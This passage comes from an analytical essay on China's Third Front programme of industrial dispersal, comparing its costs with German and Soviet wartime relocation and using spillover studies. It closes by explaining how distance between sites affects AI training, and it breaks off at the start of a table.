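Meyskens is more sympathetic. He concedes that the Third Front may have gone too far, but sees it as a response to real danger and no stranger than the superpowers' excesses, such as building thousands of nuclear weapons. His account helps explain why sensible people supported the program, but it doesn't show that the money was well spent, because the superpowers may have wasted theirs too.

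He also told Galway that he had found no instance of the leaders discussing a lighter Third Front alongside continued investment on the coast. Yet Mao's colleagues had at first wanted only a few selected projects alongside their coastal plan. That was at least the beginning of an alternative, though they may never have developed it fully.

### When dispersal pays

The argument can be put as a simple rule. Let p be the chance of an attack without dispersal and q the chance with it. Let D be the damage an attack would do without dispersal and d the damage it would do with it. The expected gain from dispersal is then

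G = p(D − d) + (p − q)d.

The expected benefit of dispersal, G, is the sum of two parts. The first is the damage dispersal avoids if an attack comes, multiplied by the chance of an attack. The second is the reduction in that chance, multiplied by the damage that dispersal would not have prevented. Dispersal is worthwhile if G is larger than the cost of dispersing.

The assumed cost of the Third Front is 100 billion yuan, which is half of what China spent and fits a relative yield of 0.5. The assumed damage from a major attack is 1,000 billion yuan without dispersal, about three years of industrial output at the 1975 level, and 700 billion with it. The damage figures are invented and serve only to illustrate the method.

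| Chance of attack without dispersal | Gain if dispersal doesn't change the chance (billion yuan) | Gain if it cuts the chance by a quarter | Gain if it halves the chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30 | 48 | 65 |
| 20% | 60 | 95 | 130 |
| 30% | 90 | 143 | 195 |
| 40% | 120 | 190 | 260 |

If dispersal only limits the damage from an attack, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 33 per cent. If it also halves that chance, the threshold falls to 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, the case for the Third Front would therefore depend on whether it deterred anyone, which is the part of the record with the least evidence.

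Deterrence matters even more when lives are counted. Moving factories would have saved few of the people in the big cities, so their deaths belong in both D and d. Including them barely changes the damage avoided, but it greatly raises the value of each percentage point taken off the chance of war.

The gain could be smaller because the chance of attack should cover only the years when the plants were working. If half of a 20 per cent risk fell before they opened, the 10 per cent row of the table applies. Dispersal could also reduce the gain by making an attack more likely, if an enemy noticed it and struck before it was finished. If that raised the chance of attack from 20 to 25 per cent, the gain would fall from 60 billion yuan to 25 billion.

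Under the same rule, some parts of the programme were also easier to justify than others. If the two working copies of the nuclear plants each cost as much as the unfinished Project 816, they cost about 1.5 billion yuan together. If the government valued avoiding a break of several years in its weapons programme at 10 billion yuan, a 15 per cent chance of a strike would have justified them. American and Soviet officials did discuss such a strike. The steelworks and machine plants cost far more, and were justified only if a much larger war was likely.

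## Closing, moving out and the later growth of the host regions

By the time the government decided what to do with the Third Front's plants, it had already stopped giving the interior extra money. In *Employment Implications of Defence Cutbacks in China*, a paper for the International Labour Organisation, Lin (1989) calculates that the eight main Third Front provinces' share of national capital construction fell from almost 48 per cent in 1970 to less than 29 per cent in 1978. Those provinces still had the plants, many of them in valleys that planners would not have chosen in peacetime.

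### Keep, convert, move or close

Around 1979 the government decided that most Third Front enterprises should serve civilian needs. In the early 1980s it set up an office under the State Council, China's cabinet, to run the restructuring. The official view of the danger of war changed more slowly. Deng Xiaoping did not tell the Central Military Commission until June 1985 that a large-scale world war might not break out for a relatively long time.

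The official 1985 survey gave the government a rough way to sort the enterprises. It rated about half of them basically successful, and most of these could stay where they were. Most of the others needed new products, new customers or a merger. About 140 had no future on their existing sites and had to move or close.

Converting plants to civilian production was the cheapest remedy, because a plant that had made gun parts already had lathes and workers who could use them. According to Lin, a third of the ordnance factories were to switch entirely to civilian goods and the rest were to make both civilian and military goods. In 1988 the government set aside about 150 million yuan to help Third Front enterprises make civilian products for export, and from May converted military industries got favourable tax and credit terms.

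Civilian goods made up a fifth of the output of China's military factories by value in 1983 and reportedly half in 1987. The share could have risen simply because the army was buying less, so the increase alone doesn't show that the move to civilian production was a quick success. If civilian output stays the same and military output falls by three quarters, the civilian share rises from a fifth to a half.

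Moving factories cost more. The state allocated 2 billion yuan to move about 100 factories to nearby small and medium-sized cities, and planned to finish the first phase within two years. That was about 20 million yuan per factory, and the total was only about 1 per cent of what China had spent on the Third Front. The full cost must have been higher, since each factory also lost production during the move and left behind buildings, roads and pipes that nobody else needed. Lin doesn't say how many plants the government merged or closed.

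The moves also went on for much longer than two years. Kendall (2025) writes in *Ordinary Life within an Extraordinary Project* that the 083 electronics base moved to Guiyang in the 1990s. By then the government expected Third Front enterprises to support themselves, and many left their valleys for cities where they could find customers.

Most of the factories in the government's plan went to a nearby city rather than back to the coast, so the adjustment undid much of the dispersal and remoteness but left the industry inland. This suggests officials thought many of these plants could survive in the interior if they had a normal city around them. Moving a factory 100 kilometres may also just have been cheaper than moving it 1,500, and coastal cities had little reason to take in struggling plants.

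### What happened to the workers

Lin expected the workers to fare fairly well. Consumer goods were scarce, so factories that stopped making weapons could make them instead, and the state could still assign people to jobs. But state enterprises already had an estimated 20 million more workers than they needed. Keeping everyone employed hid the problem for a while but didn't make the mountain plants profitable.

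The worst of the decline came after Lin wrote in 1989. *Afterlives of the Third Front* describes a particularly marked decline from the 1990s, which changed both the workers' circumstances and how they saw themselves. Many left the factories. Those who stayed often had to move house again, either because the factory moved out of its valley or because a growing city reached it and needed the land. In the Qiancao neighbourhood of Luzhou, an urban development project recently forced families who had come with the Third Front to move. They reacted in quite different ways, depending on how they had lived there over the decades.

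Between 1979 and 1982, 20,000 troops of the army's Engineering Corps, which had worked on the Third Front, moved to the coast to build the new economic zone at Shenzhen, often at extremely short notice. Taomo Zhou and Cuifeng Wang, who studied this group, found that political credentials earned before the reforms were the best predictor of who later prospered in the market economy.

Many of the old sites are still there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the reuse path of the Third Front construction stock space*, examined how 113 plants and mines in western Hubei alone could be reused. Elsewhere, local authorities and businesses have opened Third Front museums, parks and hotels.

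### Did the plants help the places that got them?

The places around the plants didn't necessarily decline with them. A state factory can lose money for twenty years while its former machinists start successful workshops nearby. Fan and Zou set out to measure this kind of spillover, a gain that a plant brings to other local firms.

They worked with prefectures, the administrative units between a province and a county. A typical one had about four million people in 2000. Of the 89 prefectures in the Third Front region, they excluded six provincial capitals, Chongqing and nine places that were already fairly urban in 1964, leaving 73.

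The study measured how much Third Front industry each prefecture had received by dividing the number of people working in large and medium-sized manufacturing plants in 1985 by the prefecture's total employment. This share averaged 1.1 per cent. It then looked at the share of local workers who were in manufacturing firms with no state ownership in 2004, which averaged 2.7 per cent.

A simple comparison of the two numbers would be misleading if planners had favoured places that were going to grow anyway. But the Third Front's odd siting rule helps here, because planners wanted rugged land near a railway. Fan and Zou therefore compared prefectures with similar slopes and similar distances to the railways that existed, or were under construction, in 1962. Among such prefectures, early urbanisation and industry did little to predict which ones got the plants. In simplified form, their equation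 is

private share in 2004 = β × plant share in 1985 + site criteria + starting conditions + province effect + error.

β is the change in private manufacturing's share of employment that goes with one more percentage point of employment in the big plants. The estimate is 1.6. In a prefecture with a million workers, 10,000 extra jobs in the big plants in 1985 would go with about 16,000 extra jobs in private manufacturing in 2004, if total employment stayed the same.

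They also used the timing of the railways as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a place got plants but has no other effect on its later growth. If two prefectures were equally close to a railway in 1980 but only one already had its line in 1962, that one got more factories, because planners in a hurry built along existing lines. This method gives a β of 2.1.

The second method is weaker because the first prefecture also had up to eighteen more years of trains. If those years helped private business directly, 2.1 is too high. The first method avoids this problem by comparing places at similar distances from the 1962 railway. The gap between the two estimates is within the margin of error, so 1.6 is the safer one to use.

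| Outcome in the 2017 version | Change with one more percentage point of plant employment in 1985 |
| --- | --- |
| Private manufacturing's share of employment, 2004 | +1.6 points (+2.1 with the railway instrument) |
| Share in private firms founded between 1985 and 1998 | +0.5 points |
| Productivity of private manufacturing firms, 2004 | about +10% |
| Manufacturing wages, 2005 | about +3% |
| Share of workers from other prefectures, 2005 | almost none |
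| Manufacturing's share among workers with rural registration, 2005 | +0.23 points |

The rise in private employment probably did not come mainly from old state plants under new owners. Employment in firms founded between 1985 and 1998 (shown in a separate row) rose by about as much, relative to its average, as private employment as a whole. Those firms were new and started before the main wave of privatisation. Employment also rose in firms with fewer than 25 workers, and hardly any of these can have been former Third Front plants, which typically had more than 1,000.

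Another check comes from the truck works at Shiyan, which the planners had at one stage decided to put in Xiangxi, in western Hunan. The search team worried that Xiangxi's valleys weren't steep enough. By 2004 private manufacturing employed 5.6 per cent of workers in Shiyan and 2 per cent in Xiangxi. The figure was 1.4 per cent in a comparison that Fan and Zou built from similar prefectures that had received no large plants. Xiangxi was close to that figure, so the planners probably hadn't been picking places for some hidden economic promise, though this is only one case.

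The gains seem to have come from local people changing jobs. Plants did not draw in workers from other prefectures, but they raised the share of rural people who worked in factories. That increase is only weakly significant and small compared with the other effects. Fan and Zou think it is an underestimate, because many farmers who found factory work later changed their registration to urban.

About a fifth of the new private jobs were in the same industry as the plant. The share would have been about a twentieth if the plant's influence had spread evenly over the 19 industries in the data. We would expect this pattern if workers learned a trade in the plant and used it elsewhere, though private firms could also have started up to supply the plant or buy from it.

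### Two gaps in the evidence

Wang, Pang and colleagues make the sharpest criticism of Fan and Zou's study in *工业投资的长期效应*, a study of factories that moved inland during the war against Japan. They point out that the Third Front region overlaps heavily with China's wartime rear. Prefectures with more wartime industry may have received more Third Front plants, and they may also have had a better start for other reasons. The criticism is of a 2015 version of Fan and Zou's study, but the 2017 version doesn't fully answer it, because its control for early industry comes from a survey in 1936, the year before the wartime relocation began. The 1964 urban share would pick up some of the difference, and leaving out Chongqing and the provincial capitals probably removes more.

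The other gap is in how they measure investment. Their list leaves out weapons plants that the military controlled directly, although the whole programme was meant to produce war materiel. It also counts jobs in plants that were running in 1985, which Fan and Zou acknowledge is a measure of what the investment produced rather than of the money spent. The ironworks that the government abandoned at Wuyang and the caves of Project 816 would add nothing to a prefecture's score. Their β therefore shows what a working plant did for its neighbours. The return on an average yuan of Third Front money was lower, because some of that money never produced a working plant.

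### Why the country could still lose

Even if every local gain is real, the same plants would have brought gains elsewhere. Fan and Zou have no direct estimate of those gains, so they use a model to work out what would have to be true for the country to benefit.

Imagine moving one state plant from an ordinary prefecture elsewhere (E) to one in the Third Front region (T). In simplified form, national income changes by

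ΔY = (π<sub>T</sub> − π<sub>E</sub>) + (g<sub>T</sub>m<sub>T</sub> − g<sub>E</sub>m<sub>E</sub>) + (w<sub>T</sub> − w<sub>E</sub>).

Here π is the plant's own profit, m is the number of workers who switch from farming to manufacturing because of the plant, g is the extra output from each switch, and w is the income gained through higher local wages.

The first part is negative because manufacturing was 15 to 30 per cent less productive in the Third Front region, so the same plant would earn less there. In the second part, g was about a quarter higher outside the region because factory workers there produced more. To make up for this, a plant inside the region would have to draw about 24 per cent more farmers into manufacturing.

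Some theories of development predict this. A poor region may stay poor because nobody there has the savings or skills to start a factory, and one large plant could start its growth. If so, spillovers should be largest in the poorest places. Fan and Zou split their 73 prefectures into a more urban half and a less urban half, using 1964 figures. They estimated β at 1.68 in the more urban half and 1.58 in the less urban half. Wages also responded similarly in both halves. An equal percentage rise is worth more where wages and factory employment are higher, so the third part is negative too. They conclude that people in the Third Front region gained at the expense of the country as a whole.

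This conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for equal spillovers is weaker than it looks. The two numbers are similar, but their margins of error are wide enough that the less urban half could have had an advantage of 24 per cent. Both halves were also poor, and on average only about 9 per cent of people in the more urban half lived in towns, against 5 per cent in the other, so we can learn little about a coastal city from comparing them. Fan and Zou partly address this by checking whether the most industrial prefectures had become so crowded that productivity fell, and they found no sign that this had happened.

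In the 2021 published version, Fan and Zou still conclude that the programme "likely hurt the aggregate efficiency". They still find no evidence that spillovers were stronger in poorer places, and they add that the programme reduced regional inequality. Their test shows the direction of the national effect but not its size, so it supports the loss estimated from provincial output but does not make that estimate more precise.

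The 2017 version exaggerates how far the programme shifted industry when it says that the region's eight provinces made about 37 per cent of China's industrial output in 1985, up from less than 10 per cent in 1960. The paper's own list of plants makes the 1985 figure doubtful. The region had 13 per cent of the large and medium-sized plants founded before 1964 and 32 per cent of those founded between 1964 and 1978, so its share of both groups together must be between the two. A share of plants isn't the same as a share of output, but the region's plants would have had to be unusually productive to reach 37 per cent.

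Lin puts Third Front industries at 25 per cent of national output in the early 1980s, for a slightly different set of provinces. The starting figure also looks too low, since Marukawa's eleven provinces and regions already had about 26 per cent of heavy-industrial output in 1965. The true share in 1985 was probably about a quarter. Fan and Zou's estimates of β don't depend on either figure.

### Soviet-aided plants that later held their counties back

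A study of an earlier programme gives reason to doubt that the local gains will last. In *Industrial clusters in the long run*, Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026) followed the counties around 149 large plants that China built with Soviet help in the 1950s. In 1982 these counties were 80 per cent more productive than similar counties without a plant, but by 2010 they were 20 per cent less productive.

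Their method also depends on the fear of bombing. When planners chose the sites, Soviet and North Korean airfields could help defend parts of China against American bombers. After the break with Moscow, the Soviet airfields became a threat. So some counties had gained a plant because of protection that disappeared a few years later. Heblich and colleagues first matched each of 98 counties that had a plant nearby with one that looked equally suitable on economic grounds, then used exposure to air attack in 1953 as the instrument, while controlling for exposure in 1964.

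Spillovers explain only part of the 80 per cent lead. Until the reforms, the state decided where workers and capital went, and kept supplying these plants and the economies around them. Heblich and colleagues therefore treat everything the counties received under planning as part of the head start. The later fall is more surprising, because most of the big plants adapted to the market and remained leaders in their industries.

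The problem was in the other local firms, which were less productive and less innovative than similar firms elsewhere and charged higher prices relative to their costs, a sign of weak competition. Many supplied the big plant or bought from it, and with such a secure partner they had little reason to develop anything new. Other industries stayed small and scattered. Potential founders were less likely to be running a company in these counties, partly because some had left to start businesses elsewhere.

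| | Fan and Zou | Heblich and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants | Third Front plants, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s | 149 Soviet-aided plants from the 1950s |
| Places | 73 interior prefectures | 98 counties with a plant nearby and 98 without |
| Compared with | Interior prefectures with fewer plant jobs | Counties equally suited to industry |
| Last main results | 2004–2005 | 2010 |
| Finding | More private manufacturing and higher productivity | An early lead, then lower productivity |

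Heblich and colleagues suggest that remoteness may explain the difference. The Soviet-aided plants went to places with good transport and market access, where other industries might have grown if the plant had not dominated the local economy. A mountain prefecture in Guizhou had few other industries to crowd out, so a plant there could bring skills that would otherwise not have arrived for decades. A host region's growth also looks stronger when compared with that of another poor mountain prefecture than with that of a well-connected county that is free to specialise in whatever it can sell.

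Timing may also matter. In 2010 most of the Soviet-aided plants were at least fifty years old, whereas in 2004 most Third Front plants were between thirty and forty. If the Third Front's host regions decline as the Soviet-aided plants' regions did, the decline would show up only in data from the 2020s. Fan and Zou's results can't rule out a later decline.

### Mianyang and Panzhihua

Mianyang is the usual example of a Third Front success. When the Communists took power, its urban area covered one square kilometre, and its only industry was a power plant. By 2001 it had the second-largest economy of any city in Sichuan, after Chengdu, and it held that rank through 2009. Chen argues that such cases show the Third Front could leave a useful local legacy even if it was costly for the country.

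But Chen's figures also show that Mianyang's economy grew more slowly than Sichuan's as a whole. Its output rose from 33 billion yuan in 2001 to 82 billion in 2009, while its share of the province's output fell from 7.5 to 5.8 per cent. The earthquake of May 2008 hit the area hard, but it explains only part of this fall, because the share was already down to 6.4 per cent in 2007. Although Mianyang has many of the country's leading defence institutes, its output per head in 2009 was about 16,500 yuan, compared with 17,300 in Sichuan as a whole.

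It is hard to say how much of this resembles the decline that Heblich and colleagues found. Mianyang's institutes worked on several different technologies, so the city didn't depend on a single plant. But much of their work was military and secret, which would make it harder for a local engineer to build a business from it. Mianyang was also less isolated than most Third Front sites, so some of its growth would probably have come without the programme.

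Panzhihua had fewer options. It grew up around one steelworks and the ore beside it, and there would have been no city there without them. A steelworks can support a city for decades, but it does little to prepare people for other kinds of work. Dai (2019), in *Structural Issues Confronting China's Third-front Resource-based Cities*, uses Panzhihua as a case study of the decline of Third Front cities that depend on a natural resource, and blames politics as well as economics.

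### The strategic hinterland

In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership returned to the idea of an industrial rear, resolving at a meeting known as the third plenum to "develop China's strategic hinterland and ensure backup plans for key industries". Some people call this the "new third front", though the government doesn't. According to the South China Morning Post, observers think it may have a military side, but its main purpose seems to be economic security. The United States has restricted China's access to technology, and many foreign companies and governments want to depend less on Chinese suppliers.

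The phrase "backup plans" suggests duplication more than dispersal, so nobody would need to spread a plant's workshops over ten valleys. Building inland should also cost less than in the 1960s. The interior now has railways, large cities and experienced workers, so a new plant there would probably come much closer to matching a coastal plant's output than the Third Front's plants did.

Factories built for an emergency can end up idle if it doesn't come, as some Third Front arms plants largely did in the 1980s. An inland plant that sells to ordinary customers would avoid this, but it would then compete with the coastal plant it was supposed to back up.

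Distance from the coast also doesn't protect a factory from an embargo. If a factory in Shanghai and its copy in Sichuan both need the same imported machine, an export ban stops them both. To guard against that, China would need a second supplier of the machine, and that supplier could be anywhere in the country.

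## How much of the loss came from dispersal itself

The provincial comparison gave the Third Front's heavy industry a relative yield of 0.38, which combines the effects of everything that went wrong. A typical plant was far from its suppliers, its builders had rushed it, and its ministry kept changing the plans, so we can't tell from its output alone how much it lost by being dispersed.

Other countries have moved industry under threat of attack without facing all these problems at once. Germany scattered its aircraft factories, but within an industrial country. The Soviet Union moved factories very far but didn't usually split them up among mountain valleys.

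### Germany scattered its aircraft factories

The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) is the fullest account of the German case. The survey's investigators visited factories, questioned officials and analysed government records after the war. In 1942 the German Air Ministry finished a plan to disperse the whole aircraft industry. Manufacturers thought it wasteful and the high command thought it defeatist, so the government didn't order general dispersal until February 1944, when American bombers with fighter escorts were reaching targets deep inside Germany.

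Officials then planned to break up 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and had set up about 300 of these by the end of the war. Engine makers spread their production from 51 plants to 249 sites between April and August 1944.

German aircraft output kept rising until the autumn of 1944. Germany built 39,807 aircraft that year, far more than the 22,440 Allied intelligence had estimated. The industry had started with about twice the capacity it needed, because most plants worked only one shift. Managers could run extra shifts to build up a stock of parts before they moved a workshop, and they usually sent the workers with the machines. Even so, moving engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen set Junkers back three months. Junkers put its total spending on dispersal at about 50 million marks.

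The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that Germany lost production of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it built 53,000. It attributes roughly half of the loss to bomb damage and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. Dispersal therefore accounts for about 9,000 aircraft, or 14.5 per cent of the 62,000 that Germany would have built if it had suffered the same bomb damage without dispersing. However, the damage would have been different without dispersal, and the survey judges that an industry left in its old plants would probably have lost as much production or more.

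Some of the 9,000 were lost during the moves, and the rest because small plants were harder to run. Karl Frydag, who chaired the industry's main committee, estimated that dispersal required 20 per cent more workers, to carry parts, inspect them and chase late deliveries. Each new site needed managers and a set of tools, and toolmakers couldn't keep up. Engineers had to get each design change to every site that made the part. Erhard Milch, who had run aircraft procurement, blamed short production runs for much of the industry's inefficiency. These men had reason to exaggerate, since the investigators found that every senior official they questioned was shifting blame. But any manufacturer would expect the problems they listed after dividing a factory into ten.

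Dispersed production finally broke down because transport failed. The factories were still making parts in late 1944, but bombed railways could no longer carry the parts to the assembly plants. By then the government was trying to bring production back together, underground and in huge concrete bunkers.

If dispersed sites held half of the industry's capacity on average over those eighteen months, the German loss implies that their relative yield was 0.71. Frydag's figure of 20 per cent more workers for the same output means each worker produced 17 per cent less, which gives a higher relative yield of 0.83.

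### The Soviet Union moved its factories east

When Germany invaded in June 1941, about 80 per cent of Soviet military industry was in the west of the country, according to Naughton. The government had no plan for moving it. Harrison (1992) explains in *Barbarossa* that the idea that an invader might get deep into Soviet territory had become treasonous, so nobody could safely prepare for it. A few of Stalin's deputies improvised the evacuation while the German army advanced.

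*Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943* counts 1,523 large enterprises involved in defence production among the organisations that moved in 1941 and 1942, most of them to the Urals, western Siberia and Central Asia. The share of Soviet aircraft factories in the east rose from 7 per cent in 1940 to 77 per cent in 1942, according to figures cited in Harrison's *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (1994).

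Aircraft production fell from over 2,200 a month in the third quarter of 1941 to barely 1,000 in the fourth, when many of the factories were on trains, then recovered to an average of more than 2,100 in 1942. Production of medium and heavy tanks fell less, from 540 to 400 a month. The relocation was complete by early 1943, about a year and a half after it began.

The burden of the evacuation is hard to value in money because civilians bore most of it, through their labour, food and transport. The regions that received the factories lacked workers, housing, electricity and almost everything else they needed, and Harrison writes that the evacuation plunged them into crisis. The whole economy shrank by at least two fifths between 1940 and 1942. Much of that fall was due to the German occupation, which was also the main reason total industrial output stayed below its pre-war level until 1944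 (Harrison, *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*).

The quick recovery in aircraft output also hides some of the production lost by moving. Output per worker in the main defence industries at least doubled during the war, as factories went from small batches to mass production. Other countries at war made similar gains, so Soviet factories would probably have made more aircraft if they could have stayed where they were.

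Even with that allowance, the Third Front's truck works at Shiyan took far longer, about seventeen years from the choice of site to full production. Soviet managers brought working machines and proven designs, whereas Shiyan was largely a new plant. They also had first call on Soviet steel, power and labour. But they had less warning than the Chinese planners and often had to move farther, so neither distance nor haste alone can explain why Shiyan took seventeen years.

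The choice of region helped too. Naughton points out that the area around Magnitogorsk, a large steelworks in the Urals, had been making iron and shipping it to Moscow for centuries. In the 1950s Magnitogorsk was the cheapest source of steel for the Moscow region, even after transport costs. A steelworks can therefore be far from its customers and still be a good investment.

### China's wartime base in Sichuan

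China had also moved factories inland after Japan invaded in 1937, when the Nationalists relocated them to Sichuan and neighbouring provinces. There seem to be no reliable figures for what the move cost or how long the factories took to restart.

In 1936, less than 10 per cent of Sichuan's industrial output was producer goods, the machines and materials that other industries use. By 1943 the share was 40 per cent. So the refugees built up heavy industry there within about six years, though the share doesn't measure how efficient it was.

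After the war most of the immigrant workers and many of the factories moved back to the coast, and Naughton reports that industrial production in Sichuan fell substantially. The province kept a few important enterprises, including a steel mill at Chongqing. It also kept the results of wartime surveys, which had found the ore that later supplied Panzhihua.

The return to the coast suggests that Sichuan was a poor place for these factories once they no longer needed protection. But the army had also stopped buying weapons, and many people wanted to go home. The state assigned the Third Front's workers to their jobs, so they had much less choice. State ministries could also keep a badly placed factory open for decades, prolonging its losses.

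### Distance, scatter or lack of preparation

We can use these cases to divide the Third Front's loss roughly between scatter and remoteness. The German figures give a relative yield of 0.71 to 0.83 for scatter. Fan and Zou found that manufacturing was 15 to 30 per cent less productive in the Third Front region than elsewhere, which gives a relative yield of 0.70 to 0.85 for remoteness. If the two effects multiply, plants that were both scattered and remote would have had a relative yield of 0.50 to 0.71.

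The last column of the table gives L = s(1 − r) for heavy industry, where the Third Front provinces received half the investment.

| | Relative yield | Loss of new heavy-industrial output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scatter alone | 0.71–0.83 | 8–15% |
| Remoteness alone | 0.70–0.85 | 8–15% |
| Scatter and remoteness | 0.50–0.71 | 15–25% |
| The Third Front as measured | 0.38 | 31% |

By this estimate, scatter alone would have caused a loss a quarter to a half as large as the Third Front's, and remoteness would have caused about the same. The remaining 6 to 16 points, a large share, would be due to haste, unfinished plants and the other causes. Better preparation could have prevented most of these problems.

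The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of German capacity was dispersed. If only a third was, the relative yield of the German sites falls to 0.56, and scatter and remoteness together could explain nearly all of the Third Front's shortfall. I think the milder figures are a better guide to peacetime, though, because the German loss includes disruption from the moves and the bombing of railways. Many Third Front plants were also built entirely within a single valley, so the German figures overstate their loss from scatter.

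The estimate for remoteness, by contrast, probably understates the loss at a factory up a mountain road, because Fan and Zou compared whole regions, including inland cities with good railways. Their figure may also include some of the loss from scatter, since some plants in the region were scattered.

How long the loss lasts also depends on its cause. Suppose a factory loses three months of output when it moves, as Junkers may have done, and then, by Frydag's figure, needs 20 per cent more workers to produce the same output for as long as it stays dispersed. If its workforce stays the same size, it loses a sixth of its output every year. Once it has been dispersed for more than eighteen months, this yearly loss adds up to more than it lost in the move.

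The Soviet evacuation seems to have caused mostly a one-off delay, followed by prolonged spending on housing, power and railways. The Third Front also caused both temporary and continuing losses. The Shiyan works started slowly but eventually reached full production in the same valleys. It still had to move parts between 23 sub-factories every day, just as lorries still had to take drinking water to the bearing factory at Hailin.

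### Haste, caves, secrecy and spare copies

The clearest evidence on haste comes from the railways. The Xiangfan–Chongqing line needed about six more years of work after it opened. These extra repairs were mostly due to haste rather than dispersal, because any large country has to build railways to remote places, and this line would have crossed the same mountains if it had been built more slowly.

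Speed did much less harm when the builders were experienced. The Guangyuan reactor was built during the same rush but reached full power quickly, partly because many of its operators had come from the Jiuquan reactor. A country that has to disperse in a hurry would therefore do better to copy plants it already knows how to run.

Hiding plants in caves was another expensive choice, and Germany paid for it as well. The Messerschmitt company compared an underground plant at Kematen with a factory of wooden buildings in a forest at Gauting:

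| | Forest factory | Underground plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost (marks) | 700,000 | 4,076,000 |
| Building time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Usable production space (square feet) | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

The underground plant cost about thirteen times as much per usable square foot. Other German firms had the same trouble with damp as the Third Front did. Humidity corroded precision tools in one salt mine, and cold draughts and damp made many workers ill in a gypsum mine near Heidelberg. The Allies never located any of the forest factories, so a small machine shop didn't need a cave to stay hidden, though trees might not have hidden a steelworks.

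Secrecy affected more than the cost of construction. Meyskens mentions that Third Front workers received a "subsidy to keep secrets". Secrecy would also have made it harder for a factory to look for customers or learn from others making similar products. Nobody has measured these effects, and most arms factories keep secrets wherever they are.

Duplication lowers output per yuan only if one of the copies stands idle. The duplicate nuclear plants that worked, Guangyuan and Heping, both produced material for weapons. In Germany, several companies built the same aircraft with matching tools. When a raid in May 1944 destroyed the only plant that supplied Focke-Wulf with tail sections, two other manufacturers had enough spare tail sections to keep its assembly lines going. But many Third Front arms plants were much less useful in peacetime because the army had no orders for them.

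### Planning, the Cultural Revolution and changes of plan

China's planners set prices themselves, so they could learn little from a factory's accounts about what a bad site was costing. But the coast had the same system, so planning can explain the low relative yield inland only if it did more harm there. It probably did, because ministries could put plants where no private company would have built and then keep them open.

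But planners can recognise costs without market prices. Harrison reports that Soviet officials talked in the 1930s about dispersing defence factories to the interior, but did nothing because it was always cheaper to expand where production was already concentrated. Chinese planners also had some idea of the cost. The first draft of China's Third Five-Year Plan favoured the coast, but Mao overruled it for military reasons.

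The Cultural Revolution may have hurt the coast more than the Third Front, so it may not explain the loss. Meyskens finds that it disrupted Third Front work less than work in the rest of the country, because central officials protected units that mattered to national security. Panzhihua was among the places that suffered less. If the turmoil cut the return on coastal investment by 10 per cent more than the return inland, the Third Front's relative yield without it would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.38.

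The protection was uneven, though. The weapons laboratory lost most of its senior scientists to persecution, and the submarine-reactor base was set back about two years. So the Cultural Revolution delayed some projects, even if it doesn't explain why the interior as a whole did worse than the coast.

The effects of changes of plan are easier to separate from those of location. Naughton reports that Guizhou's heavy industrial output fell sharply between 1971 and 1973, with steel falling especially fast. The factories were in the same valleys throughout, so their location can't explain the drop. Leaders in Beijing had begun to lose interest in the programme. Naughton also argues that an important reason China spread its money over too many projects was that it kept starting new investment strategies before finishing the old ones.

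Mao's government was unusually prone to this, but wartime Germany did it too. In June 1944 the engine maker BMW began moving into a railway tunnel near Strasbourg. It finished in September but had to abandon the tunnel before producing much because Allied armies were approaching. Dispersal takes time, and the threat may change before the move is finished.

### Which costs another dispersal would share

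The table divides the costs into those that come with dispersal, those that better execution could avoid, and those particular to Mao's China. Some causes belong partly to two groups.

| Cause | Type of cost | How firm is this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scattering workshops | Inherent, and lasts as long as the sites depend on each other | Firm that it costs something; the size rests on German estimates and an assumed dispersed share |
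| Remoteness and terrain | Avoidable where safe sites exist near towns and railways | Fairly firm; Germany scattered its plants without going to remote places, and Magnitogorsk was far away but cheap |
| Haste | Avoidable if preparation starts early | Firm for the railways; no good measure for factories |
| Caves | Avoidable, unless the plant must survive a direct attack | Firm that they cost more; the price comparison covers only two German plants |
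| Duplication | Inherent if the spare copy stands idle, small if both copies are useful | Fairly firm, from the nuclear plants and German aircraft makers |
| Secrecy | Partly inherent, since a hidden site must stay secret | Weak; nobody has measured its effect on output |
| Planning without prices | Particular to planned economies such as Mao's China | Moderate; it harmed the coast too, and Soviet planners had avoided costly inland sites |
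| Cultural Revolution | Particular to Mao's China | Firm that it was particular to China; weak on how much it cost the Third Front |
| Changes of plan and unfinished projects | Partly avoidable, but a risk whenever the threat may pass before the work is done | Firm that it caused losses; uncertain how much |

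## What distance does to AI training and experiments

Germany's aircraft industry kept losing output after its factories had moved, because the scattered workshops needed one another's parts every day. Chips at separate sites lose time this way only when they need one another's results, and how often that happens depends on the work they are doing.

### Why the chips sit together

A language model predicts text using a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change every parameter so that the model would have predicted the batch slightly better, and make the changes. Engineers call the list of proposed changes the gradient.

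Training a model on a single chip would take far too long, so developers give a copy of the model to each of many groups of chips and divide the batch among them. Each group computes a slightly different gradient, and before the next step the groups average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps their copies identical. A copy of a large model is also too big for one chip, so the chips within a group must exchange partial results many times in every step. Distance hampers these exchanges the most, and the methods described below keep them within a site.

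*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes standard training as needing several thousand chips in one place, connected by fast cables. If one chip fails, the whole run may stop.

Other kinds of work need less communication between sites. A small experiment fits inside one site, so only its code, data and results have to move in or out. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The chips that generate the attempts need only a fairly recent copy of the model.

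The research organisation Epoch AI describes one such run, INTELLECT-2, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The company Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 separate nodes, and the nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. In runs of this type, the generating nodes often use a model two to five steps out of date so that they can keep working while a new one arrives.

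Sites need almost no communication with each other to serve users, since one group of chips can generate a whole answer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that spreading sites out to bring them closer to users would save at most about 25 milliseconds, while users already wait seconds for an answer to begin.

| Work | What travels between sites | How often |
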